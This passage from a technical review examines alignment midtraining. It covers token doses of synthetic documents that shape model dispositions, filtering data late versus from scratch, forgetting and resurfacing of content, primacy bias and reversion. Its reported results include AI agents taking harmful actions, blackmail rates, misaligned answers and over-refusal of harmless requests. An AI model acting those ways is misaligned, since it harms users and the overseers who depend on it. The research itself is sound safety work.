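The baselines in the email test skipped the document stage instead of training on other text, so some of the reduction could come from further training in general. The models also seem to have been trained on the documents after the developer's post-training, because Qwen3-32B has no released base version and Baines and colleagues used the assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B when they repeated the test. We therefore can't tell from the test whether the documents' effect would have survived post-training.

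Baines and colleagues' replication supports the main result but also shows its limits. The released checkpoints took harmful actions 3% and 11% of the time, close to the published rates. When 2% of the fine-tuning conversations contradicted the spec, the rate for their own Qwen2.5 model rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. When 20% of the conversations contradicted the spec, their model's rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training.

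They also repeated the cheese test on six models and checked whether the documents and the conversations achieved more together than separately:

interaction = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model showed the intended value. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero.

### Three thousand documents about compassion

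*Alignment midtraining for animals* tested a much smaller number of tokens and tracked their effect through later training. For the paper, the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning had a language model write about 3,000 reports, memos and articles saying that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for animals. The paper gives their total length as 3 million tokens in one place and 5.12 million in another.

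The team trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the documents, using LoRA. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, about 190,000 tokens in total. Both copies then went through ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals. The test, ANIMA, has 26 questions about situations that affect animals, and another language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria.

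| Later instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead fell from 36 points to 6, then to almost nothing. Both models' scores rose between the last two rows, although the added examples had nothing to do with animals, so the test evidently measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

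The models in this comparison differed in both the format of their text and the number of training tokens, which varied 27-fold. In a cleaner comparison, a control model trained on documents about urban density, written in the same way as the animal documents, scored 44.8% on ANIMA, while the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7%. This 11-point difference is a more believable estimate of the content's effect than 36 points. The animal documents also increased compassion towards people, and this increase was still significant after instruction tuning.

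The kind of later training may matter as much as the amount. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a related model that scored 60.2% on 30 questions from a newer version of ANIMA. It scored 35.7% after training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, and 65.2% when trained on 5,000 coding examples instead. They conclude that helpfulness data erodes the model's compassion, while coding data preserves it.

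The experiment doesn't establish that, because every model in it had trained on the compassion documents. Helpfulness training might lower any model's score by changing how it writes. The helpfulness model also did 25.5 points worse than the coding model on a broader English test of moral reasoning, which is some evidence for this. Seawell and colleagues would need to give the same later training to a model that hadn't trained on the documents to separate the two explanations.

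### Doses that have changed dispositions

Three more studies help fill in the range. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained base versions of Claude on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on documents that confine unsafe behavior to a specially marked context, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice inside that context and tested it outside. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a training run on Tice and colleagues' documents without replay.

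| Study | Dose | Close to the training text | Unrelated tests | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 3 to 5 million | Compassion for animals 77%, comparison model 40% | More compassion for people; no clear change in power-seeking | Lead gone after 5,000 examples |
| Kutasov and colleagues | 14 million | Not reported | Fewer harmful actions; a larger set cut blackmail from 65% to 19% | Gains from such documents survived reinforcement learning |
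| Li and colleagues | 41 million in the scaling test | Not reported | Harmful actions by email agents 5% and 7%, down from 68% and 54% | Lead vanished on one model with the most reasoning examples |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million | Followed the charter 90% of the time, control 37% | No comparison with a control | 13% after a few conflicting examples, control 5% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million | Harmful advice 21%, baseline 49% | Other misalignment 17%, baseline 41% | All scores are from after post-training; weaker evidence at two other model sizes |
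| OpenAI | 340 million | Small differences, in the expected order | No consistent difference | Effects tended to disappear |
| Tice and colleagues, continued runs | 500 million | Misaligned answers 0.9%, down from 44.7% | Questions without matching documents 12.6%, unaltered model 29.2% | 15.2%, unaltered model 34.9% |
| Minder and colleagues, late arm | Each reflection once | About as good as early insertion | No effect on risky choices | All scores are from after post-training |
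| Biderman and colleagues | 21 billion | Less stereotyped pronoun choices | Less bias on a second test | Not tested |

There is no sign of a number of tokens above which documents reliably change a model's behavior. Fourteen million tokens of stories changed how Claude models acted in fictional workplaces, while 340 million tokens of scenarios made no consistent difference to OpenAI's agents. The models, documents and later training all differed, so the table is useful only for choosing a range of token counts to test.

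The content of the documents can matter more than their number. About half of Baines and colleagues' documents worked through a specific dispatch decision. When they replaced these with general descriptions of the charter and kept the total at 50 million tokens, one model followed the charter 37% of the time instead of 65%. With the original mix, it reached 39% on just 5 million tokens.

### How the effect grows with the dose

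Baines and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many tokens to use, because they repeated the experiment with several token counts on Google's Gemma 3 models and GLM-4.5-Air. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when doing so cost more money, after fine-tuning on examples where the cheapest choice also followed the charter. Rates in brackets are for a control trained on the same number of ordinary tokens.

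| Dose | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% (21%) | – | – |
| 5 million | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | – |
| 19 to 20 million | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | 84% (53%) |
| 50 million | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | – |
| 190 million | – | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | – | – | 89% (no control) |

In the two larger Gemma models, the effect grew with the number of training tokens and had not clearly leveled off at the largest number tested for either model. In GLM-4.5-Air, the effect was flat between 190 million and 1 billion tokens. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, showed no effect at any number tested, up to 50 million tokens.

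Each figure comes from one training run, and the controls show how noisy a single run can be. The 27-billion-parameter controls differed only in how much ordinary text they had trained on, yet they ranged from 26% to 43%. A researcher who compared only two neighboring doses could easily mistake noise for a real rise or fall.

Training on a billion tokens also did little to make GLM-4.5-Air follow the charter despite the 2% of conflicting examples. The model followed it 17% of the time, compared with 13% after 190 million tokens.

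### Why a shift in the base model is not enough

A dose can change a model's answers immediately but be too small to affect the finished assistant. Before the dispatch fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 37% of the time after a dose of 5 million tokens and 38% after 50 million. After the fine-tuning, the rates were 39% and 65%. The earlier scores are a rough measure, because these models had already had some general instruction tuning and gave more unusable answers before the dispatch examples than after. Even so, comparing the doses only before the fine-tuning would have missed the benefit of the larger one.

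A second experiment by Baines and colleagues shows the same problem with persistence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about an invented version of Python, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 examples, almost all of them programs that used only some of the invented version's rules. The table shows how often the model followed the other rules.

| Dose | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
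|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 40.6% | 10.5% | 26% |
| 200 million | 74.6% | 49.6% | 66% |

Both doses had a large effect at first, but only the larger dose kept most of its effect. This result may not apply to dispositions, because the experiment tested programming rules, and the advantage of larger doses was less clear in smaller models. It is still a good reason to test persistence at more than one dose.

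Experiments usually understate the problem because their post-training is much shorter than what developers use. OpenAI researchers who imitated a production pipeline suggest that even 340 million tokens may have been too few for their model.

An effect may not appear until after post-training, as happened with Minder and colleagues' early reflections, so a base model that shows no effect hasn't necessarily been trained on too few tokens.

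### A procedure for finding the budget

The following procedure assumes a 7-billion-parameter base model and billion-token runs with half replay. That leaves 500 million tokens for synthetic documents.

1. Fill all 500 million tokens with control documents on an unrelated subject. In five further arms, replace 31, 63, 125, 250 and 500 million tokens of them with the new documents. Every arm then has the same length, learning rates and replay, so one control serves them all. Each smaller set should be part of the next, with the same number of passes.
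2. Run the control two or three times with different document orders to measure the noise. Test every arm on questions close to the documents and on behavior that the documents never describe.
3. Look for a flat response, where two successive doublings change the results by less than the noise. Make sure the test has room to register a larger effect, because a misaligned rate of 1% can hardly fall further. If the response is still growing at 500 million tokens, lengthen the runs and continue.
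4. Check capabilities against the control, with a limit on acceptable losses chosen in advance. The check should cover more than academic questions. At 190 million tokens, Baines and colleagues found that general knowledge had barely changed, but the models followed instructions slightly less well and refused more harmless requests.
5. Give identical post-training to the control, the smallest dose in the flat range and the next dose up. If the larger dose keeps clearly more of its effect, keep doubling, even though the base model's answers have stopped changing.
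6. Repeat the chosen dose and its control with new random seeds. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect, and a fresh pair of runs gives a fairer estimate.

If the effect of continued pretraining disappears after post-training at every token count tried, more tokens of the same kind may not help. Before adding more, the researcher should try documents with more worked examples or fuller explanations, or post-training that better fits the documents.

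The six arms in the first step take about 160 GPU-hours, at about 26 GPU-hours per billion tokens. Post-training three of them on 4 billion tokens each takes another 310. The whole search, before repeats, costs about $800 at Tice and colleagues' prices, compared with $35,000 for one of their complete from-scratch runs. Searching on a much smaller model would save little and could mislead, since no dose of the charter documents would have appeared to work on Gemma 3 4B.

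## Imitating the removal of data

Training on a larger amount of added documents can strengthen their effect, but there is no equivalent way to strengthen the effect of removing documents. Whatever a checkpoint has learned from the unwanted text stays in its weights until something displaces it.

### Missing text produces no gradient

The gradient from each document in a batch pushes the model towards predicting that document. Removing a document removes this push but doesn't push the model in the opposite direction. If a model can already describe how an AI system might deceive its developers, training it on recipes and tax law doesn't penalize it for this.

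Old content can still fade in two ways. Training on other text may change weights that the old content depended on, which is called interference. Weight decay, AdamW's slight pull of the weights toward zero, also shrinks the contribution of every past update. Neither process targets the text that the researcher wants to remove.

Work on machine unlearning deals with the same problem. Its aim, as *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes it, is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Retraining is the gold standard but costs too much for large language models. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2023), writes retraining as A(D ∖ z′), where A is the training algorithm, D the dataset and z′ the item to remove. With R for all the unwanted documents, and the starting weights written out, the two designs are

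from scratch: A(random weights, D ∖ R)

continued: A(θ, C ∖ R), where θ = A(random weights, B)

B is the text before the branch and C is the text after it. Continued training leaves out only the part of R that falls in C. If the researcher starts from a finished model, B is the whole original corpus, and the model has already trained on all of R. A control arm can't correct for this exposure, because both arms share it.

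### How much exposure remains

Suppose a run lasts T tokens, a share s of them is unwanted, and the branch starts after b tokens. Then

already trained on = s × b

avoided by the filtered branch = s × (T − b)

If 0.1% of the text in a run of 6 trillion tokens discusses AI, that is 6 billion tokens, and a branch that starts 60% of the way through the run has already trained on 3.6 billion of them.

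| Starting point | Already trained on | Avoided by filtering | Further training, as a share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 | 6 billion | 100% |
| 20% | 1.2 billion | 4.8 billion | 80% |
| 60% | 3.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 40% |
| 90% | 5.4 billion | 0.6 billion | 10% |
| Finished model, 1 billion more tokens | 6 billion | 1 million | about 0.02% |

In the last row, the treated arm has trained on 6 billion tokens about AI and the control on 6.001 billion, so no test is likely to detect a difference between them.

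Even the branch at 60% imitates the removal of data poorly. It has already trained on 3.6 billion tokens of the unwanted text, about seven times the amount that changed the answers of Tice and colleagues' models in continued pretraining, although ordinary discussion of AI is much less concentrated than their documents. An imperfect filter matters far less than the branch point. If the filter catches 95% of the unwanted text, a model trained from scratch still trains on 0.3 billion tokens of it, while the branch at 60% ends up with 3.72 billion, about twelve times as much.

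These figures may also be too low, because models learn from fragments inside other documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short phrases in English web pages.

### Filtering biology text from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed data and trained models from scratch to keep them from learning biology that could be misused. They tested this with questions on related but harmless facts. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining with more scientific papers and instructions.

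The stricter of two filters discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The milder filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored many of them, so this filter removed only about 5% of the midtraining documents. Other text replaced what the filters removed, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

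The test came in two forms. In one, the model chose among four options, and the researchers dropped all questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to each answer without showing it the options together. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General benchmarks |
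|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering lowered the multiple-choice score by 6 to 9 points and the other score to about chance, with no clear loss of general ability. The low scores seem to reflect missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, both gained about 2 points and the gap between them remained. The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt included a passage containing them.

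Every filtered model had a filter in both stages, and the models in the two mixed rows differ only in how strict each filter was, so those rows don't test early against late filtering. Making the midtraining filter stricter raised the multiple-choice score by about 1.5 points and lowered the other score by 0.6 to 2.3, so it had no consistent effect. No model in the study was filtered only in midtraining, so the results can't show how much late filtering alone would have achieved.

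Somebody could find out fairly cheaply. The team released the unfiltered model from the end of pretraining, and training it on a filtered version of the midtraining text would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, a eleventh of a full run. The result would give

share reproduced = (unfiltered score − late-filtered score) / (unfiltered score − fully filtered score)

If the late-filtered model scored 41% on multiple choice, for instance, late filtering would have reproduced about a quarter of the strict filter's effect. I expect the fraction to be low, because about four-fifths of the documents that the strict filter flagged were in the pretraining text.

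Training on withheld data later can nearly undo the effect of leaving it out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that such training closed the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. There is no comparable evidence that later training can undo the effect of data a model has already seen.

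The gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which a late run has to imitate, also grows with model size. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about a 30th of the compute. A continued run would have to make an unfiltered checkpoint forget enough to predict medical text as poorly as the filtered model.

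### Knowledge and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering data from the start works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers.

The results from Sam and colleagues fit this suspicion. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, behind every model that also trained on rewritten harmful pages and refusals. But filtering out discussion of AI lowered the misalignment rate of Tice and colleagues' base model from 45% to 31%, so removal can sometimes change a disposition.

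This uncertainty makes a null result hard to interpret when data is filtered only during continued pretraining. Earlier exposure to the removed data may have hidden a real effect, or filtering the whole corpus might have had no effect either.

### How fast old content fades

The best evidence on fading comes from research on contamination, where test questions and their answers get into the training text. These experiments resemble late removal because the model trains on the material for a while and then only on clean text.

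Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times into the early training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training on clean text. After about 2.5 billion tokens of clean text (20 per parameter, a common rule for how much text a model needs), the model still did better on the inserted questions than on others. After five times as much, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions the model had trained on 144 times.

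The researchers also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of an intermediate 7-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoint. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 25,000 further updates, or 13% of the remaining training. A 1-billion-parameter model forgot faster, and the two models' forgetting curves matched closely after the researchers adjusted for the ratio of the models' sizes. The number of tokens needed for forgetting therefore seems to grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

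Whether a model remembers a text also depends on when in training the text appears. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into different quarters of a 100-billion-token run. Their 1-billion-parameter model memorized the texts best when they appeared only in the last quarter, and by the end of training it had not memorized those that appeared only in the first.

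Two findings by Bordt and colleagues make late removal look less promising. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, forgetting leveled off before the advantage reached zero. They also found that questions spread evenly through training left a stronger trace than questions bunched at the beginning or end. Discussion of AI is also spread evenly through a web corpus, in many different wordings, so it may fade more slowly than a few exact test questions.

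Part of the fading can be calculated. With AdamW, each update first multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The share of an old update that remains in the weights is therefore

share remaining = Π(1 − ηᵢλ) ≈ exp(−λS)

where S is the sum of the learning rates since that update. The billion-token schedule worked out earlier has S = 0.012. With a typical λ of 0.1, 99.9% of every old update remains. Halving the old updates would take S = 6.9, or about 580 billion tokens at the same average learning rate.

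Models in Bordt and colleagues' experiments forgot faster than this formula implies, because interference adds to the forgetting caused by weight decay. But the billion-token run has only 240 updates, about 1% of the number in the OLMo experiment. The formula also covers only the direct contribution of old updates. Early text influences how all later training changes the weights, and that influence can remain after the early updates have decayed.

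### Faded content can return

A model may retain content even after its score has fallen to the control's level. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models on 25 billion tokens. For the treated models, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark. The treated models' scores jumped, then fell almost to the control's level by the end of the run.

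Both arms then went through post-training that contained none of the test questions, and the gap reopened, usually to between 2 and 4 points. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the leaked information was hidden, not erased. Some of the gaps could be noise, because they are small for benchmarks of this length and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. But the gaps appear in both model families and on both benchmarks, so chance is less likely to explain all of them.

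Other work is consistent with this. Bordt and Pawelczyk still found a significant effect of 144 repetitions after five multiples of clean training, where the earlier study had found none. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that email addresses a model had forgotten became extractable again when later training text overlapped with them.

The researcher needs to test a filtered branch after post-training as well as before it. The researcher can also train the branch on a small amount of the removed text and measure how quickly it relearns the content. If it relearns much faster than a model trained from scratch on filtered data, the branch had probably retained the content.

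### Four partial remedies

Branching earlier takes more compute but is the most dependable remedy, because it also gives the remaining content longer to fade. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) applies this idea in an unlearning algorithm with a formal guarantee. The developer saves an earlier checkpoint and returns to it when asked to delete data. The guarantee assumes that every update uses the whole dataset and that the developer adds random noise to the final weights, neither of which is true of ordinary pretraining.

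Training longer on filtered text doesn't require an early checkpoint, but the contamination results suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model would need hundreds of billions of new tokens. The control arm has to be equally long, and at that length much of the saving over a from-scratch run is lost.

Continued pretraining on filtered text does not directly remove what the checkpoint has already learned, so a researcher could apply an unlearning method first. However, these methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than erase it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B by retraining them a modest amount. The retraining reversed 27 and 30 points of the apparent forgetting for two of the methods, and the versions that regained little knowledge had mostly lost their general abilities as well.

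Continued pretraining could even undo the unlearning by itself. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject, to a model trained on unfiltered data. The effect quickly wore off when they trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject, while the models trained on filtered data from the start did not change. Using an earlier checkpoint doesn't obviously help either. In *Revisiting the Past* (2025), applying standard unlearning methods to an earlier checkpoint and adding the resulting changes to the final model usually worked worse than unlearning the final model directly.

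Training on rewritten documents also pushes a model away from what it learned earlier, and the pronoun experiment with Pythia showed that this can be effective late in training. But it doesn't test the effect of removing the documents, because the model learns something from the corrected or reversed versions, whereas a model trained on filtered text learns nothing from either version. Sam and colleagues' results suggest that the two models can differ considerably.

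Rewriting can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model fill biology papers with false information, then added the altered papers to the midtraining data of filtered models. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

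### What a late filter can establish

Testing a late filter is the right experiment for a developer who already has a base model and is deciding whether to filter its midtraining text.

If late filtering clearly reduces a model's factual knowledge, full filtering would probably reduce it at least as much, since removing the earlier text should reduce it further. It is not safe to assume the same for dispositions, because the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI may have reversed depending on when in training they were used.

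If late filtering changes nothing, the researcher can report that removing this amount of text at this point made no detectable difference. The report should state next to the result how much of that text the model still saw in training, because readers will otherwise take the result as evidence that the text doesn't matter. Late filtering also can't show that a model is ignorant of a subject or would be slow to relearn it. Showing either requires a model filtered from the start, at least for comparison.

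Where somebody has already released such a model, the researcher can turn the experiment around. With θ_f for the filtered checkpoint and C for further text without the unwanted documents R, the comparison is

Y(θ_f, C with R) − Y(θ_f, C)

This design treats removal as addition in reverse. Neither arm starts with the knowledge being studied, but the experiment measures the effect of a first exposure late in training, so recency bias can still distort the result. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered checkpoints from the end of pretraining that would suit this design for biology. To study discussion of AI, a researcher would need a checkpoint trained on data from which that subject had been filtered out.

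## Allowing for what the model has already learned

Documents added to an existing checkpoint are the last ones the model trains on, so recency bias makes even a small number of them appear to have a strong effect. But the model has already learned a great deal, and primacy bias, together with a tendency to drift back towards earlier behavior, can make their effect look weak or make it temporary. A single test straight after training measures only the net result of these opposing influences.

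Traces of training order can last a long time. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical test that still detected the order of Pythia's early training text after 70,000 further updates, or about 147 billion tokens. The trace was clearest in the largest model tested. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations also encode how recently it trained on something. But a trace that a sensitive test can detect may be too faint to change the model's behavior.

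### When early training gets in the way

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, give primacy bias a precise measure. They train one model on the target data first and another on something else first, then give both the same long second phase, which consists mostly of target data. With both losses measured on the target data,

primacy sensitivity = limit of (loss after other data first − loss after target data first)

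as the second phase grows longer. A positive value means that the early training did lasting harm to the model's fit to the later data.

The clearest results come from small image classifiers. The harmful first phase was 30,000 updates on real images with random labels, which a network can only memorize. Training then continued for 120,000 more updates, three-quarters of them on correct labels. Narrow networks were still much less accurate at the end than narrow networks that had started on correct labels, while in wide networks the gap almost disappeared. The harm to narrow networks remained even though the networks had mostly forgotten the original random labels.

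Wide networks also tended to use different units for the two tasks. This fits the idea that spare capacity lets a network learn something new without repurposing the units it already uses, although the pattern did not hold among the most active units alone.

The language models had 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters. They spent the first half of training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half on a mix that was three-quarters English. At all three sizes, the models that did not start with English ended with a higher English loss. Harwani and Zheng trained the larger models on more text, so the extra parameters were not simply spare capacity. The paper's claim that size protects a model therefore rests mainly on the image classifiers, where the amount of data stayed fixed. Released language models are closer to the paper's language models than to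 its image classifiers. Olmo 3 trained on about 850 tokens for each of its 7 billion parameters, so a checkpoint of that size may still have primacy bias.

The language results are hard to attribute to order alone, because the English-first models spent 87.5% of their updates on English and the others 37.5%. Under the definition, the second phase runs until this difference no longer matters, and Harwani and Zheng judged their phases largely long enough. But their largest models trained on only 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, little more than a byte per parameter, so part of the gap probably arises because the other models saw less English. A cleaner test would give both models the same English and the same code in opposite orders, followed by an identical final phase.

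The proposed remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the start. Each update has a 30% chance of using a batch from a fixed sample of the later text instead of the scheduled batch. In the billion-parameter models, this lowered the English loss in every condition, and the average loss over both kinds of text. It also raised the share of English updates from 37.5% to about 56%, so the same doubt applies.

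Early exposure generally helped when English came first and the specialist text later, the usual order in pretraining. When the smallest models' second phase contained no English, early exposure made little difference to code or mathematics but still improved German and Finnish. It may therefore matter most for text that is unlike what the model has already learned, as in the translation experiment described earlier.

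A researcher who branches from an early checkpoint can scatter some of the new documents through training from the branch point onwards, instead of saving them all for the end. This isn't possible with a finished checkpoint, because the early training is already over.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Primacy bias concerns how well a model learns late data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied how easily it loses what it learned. Their argument starts from the fact that a model's loss is also a measure of how compactly the model could store a text, so training a model amounts to compressing its data. A model of limited size that has to compress a huge pretraining corpus and a small alignment dataset does best by favoring the corpus. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a still smaller dataset disturbs the model,

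change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of that dataset

If the original corpus has 6 trillion tokens and the new documents have 500 million, the corpus is 12,000 times larger. The disturbance would therefore damage the fit to the new documents about 12,000 times as much as the fit to the corpus.

The proof treats the datasets as if the model compressed them all together, so the order of training doesn't affect the result. This implies that documents spread through pretraining are as fragile as the same number added at the end. But Minder and colleagues found that models trained on the same reflections early differed greatly on moral dilemmas from models trained on them late. The compression argument may explain why small doses are fragile, but it can't explain why early and late training give different results.

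Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama models in three equal steps and saved a checkpoint after each. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. They take this as evidence that moving a model back to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. The evidence is weak because some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been easier to predict.

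The other test is more convincing. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in later checkpoints (2 to 3 trillion tokens) of TinyLlama, a small open model.

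A fast fall could also mean that a model is quick to learn from the opposite examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, dealt with this by using ordinary instruction examples unrelated to safety. The models still lost some of their safety training, and lost it faster when the safe answers had followed a narrow template. Models fine-tuned to misbehave also returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data. A model therefore seems to drift towards its earlier state, whether better or worse. Varied documents should make a late intervention more durable, though these were fine-tuning experiments and the theory behind them assumes limited data.

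### Whether larger models are easier or harder to change

Harwani and Zheng conclude that larger models suffer less from primacy bias, while Ji and colleagues conclude that larger models revert more strongly. The two studies measured different things, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

| | Primacy sensitivity | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does early training limit how well a model finally learns later data? | How quickly does further training undo a small change? |
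| What differs between runs | The data in the first phase | The amount of positive fine-tuning |
| Training before the test | Long, mostly on the target data | Up to 2,000 opposing examples |
| Result in larger models | Less harm in image classifiers; harm at every size in language models | Faster initial fall |

The same large model might pick up late documents easily because it has spare capacity, then lose their effect quickly when it trains on something else. Baines and colleagues' results fit the idea that capacity helps, since no dose of their charter documents worked on the smallest Gemma model. Nobody has tested whether large models quickly lose the effect of continued pretraining on documents about AI. Until someone does, it is still worth testing whether a strong immediate effect in a large model lasts.

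### Heavily trained checkpoints

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, applied the same instruction tuning to different checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, using the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It was no better than the 1.5-trillion-token version. They found no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion tokens.

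A heavily trained model is harder to fine-tune in the sense that it can still change, but each update on new text damages more of its existing skill because the model is more fragile. Springer and colleagues tested this fragility in 30-million-parameter models by adding the same amount of random noise to the weights after different lengths of pretraining. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer.

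Rofin and colleagues attribute much of this to the falling learning rate. In SmolLM3, an open model whose developers held the rate constant for most of the run, forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply just when the rate began to fall. But Springer and colleagues' small models had all finished training at a rate of zero, so the decay can't easily explain the whole effect. Both accounts are reasons to use a checkpoint from before the decay for an experiment.

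Kim and colleagues found that late checkpoints learn less and forget more when they trained OLMo checkpoints on medical abstracts and general web text, with passages about fictional entities repeated ten times. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining gave the best overall results. Each comparison used the same learning rate for all checkpoints, which disturbs late checkpoints more because they are fragile, but the pattern held at three different rates.

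How late is too late probably depends on size. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, and larger models took longer to reach that point:

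T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. The formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter one. By this estimate, Olmo 3 7B's training ended before the decline, while Apertus 8B's, at 15 trillion tokens, continued past it. However, both models are more than 20 times larger than any the formula was fitted to, and the decline was small at first. Three of the smaller models also slowed down when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes in the data were not the only cause.

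### Measuring the disposition before training

The starting checkpoint can't replace a control arm, but the researcher should still test it, because an effect depends on how much room the score has to move. Huang and colleagues' analysis shows why. If a model picks the misaligned answer with probability p, a small push from training changes that probability by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p)

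The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same push moves a score about 25 times as far at 50% as at either extreme. A late intervention may look weak only because the checkpoint already scores close to 0% or 100% on the test.

One remedy is to choose questions on which the checkpoint starts between about 20% and 80%. Another is to report effects in log-odds as well as percentage points:

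log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This scale stretches out the extremes, and it considerably changes how persistent the effects in Tice and colleagues' study appear. The table shows the effects of their documents about aligned AI on the article questions, recalculated on this scale.

| Documents added | Effect on base model, points | Share kept after post-training | Effect on base model, log-odds | Share kept after post-training |
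|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | −35.5 | 61% | −2.08 | 61% |
| Midtraining only | −38.7 | 28% | −2.54 | 20% |
| Continued pretraining | −43.8 | 45% | −4.49 | 24% |

In percentage points, the initial effect of continued pretraining seemed only slightly larger than that of inserting the documents throughout. In log-odds it was more than twice as large, and the model kept less than a quarter of it. The floor had hidden most of the recency bias. The odd gap in persistence between the two late schedules also nearly disappears in log-odds. These figures are rough, because a rate of 0.9% is only about 24 answers and the questions differ in difficulty. The finished assistants remain close on either scale, with an effect of −1.26 for insertion throughout and −1.10 for continued pretraining.

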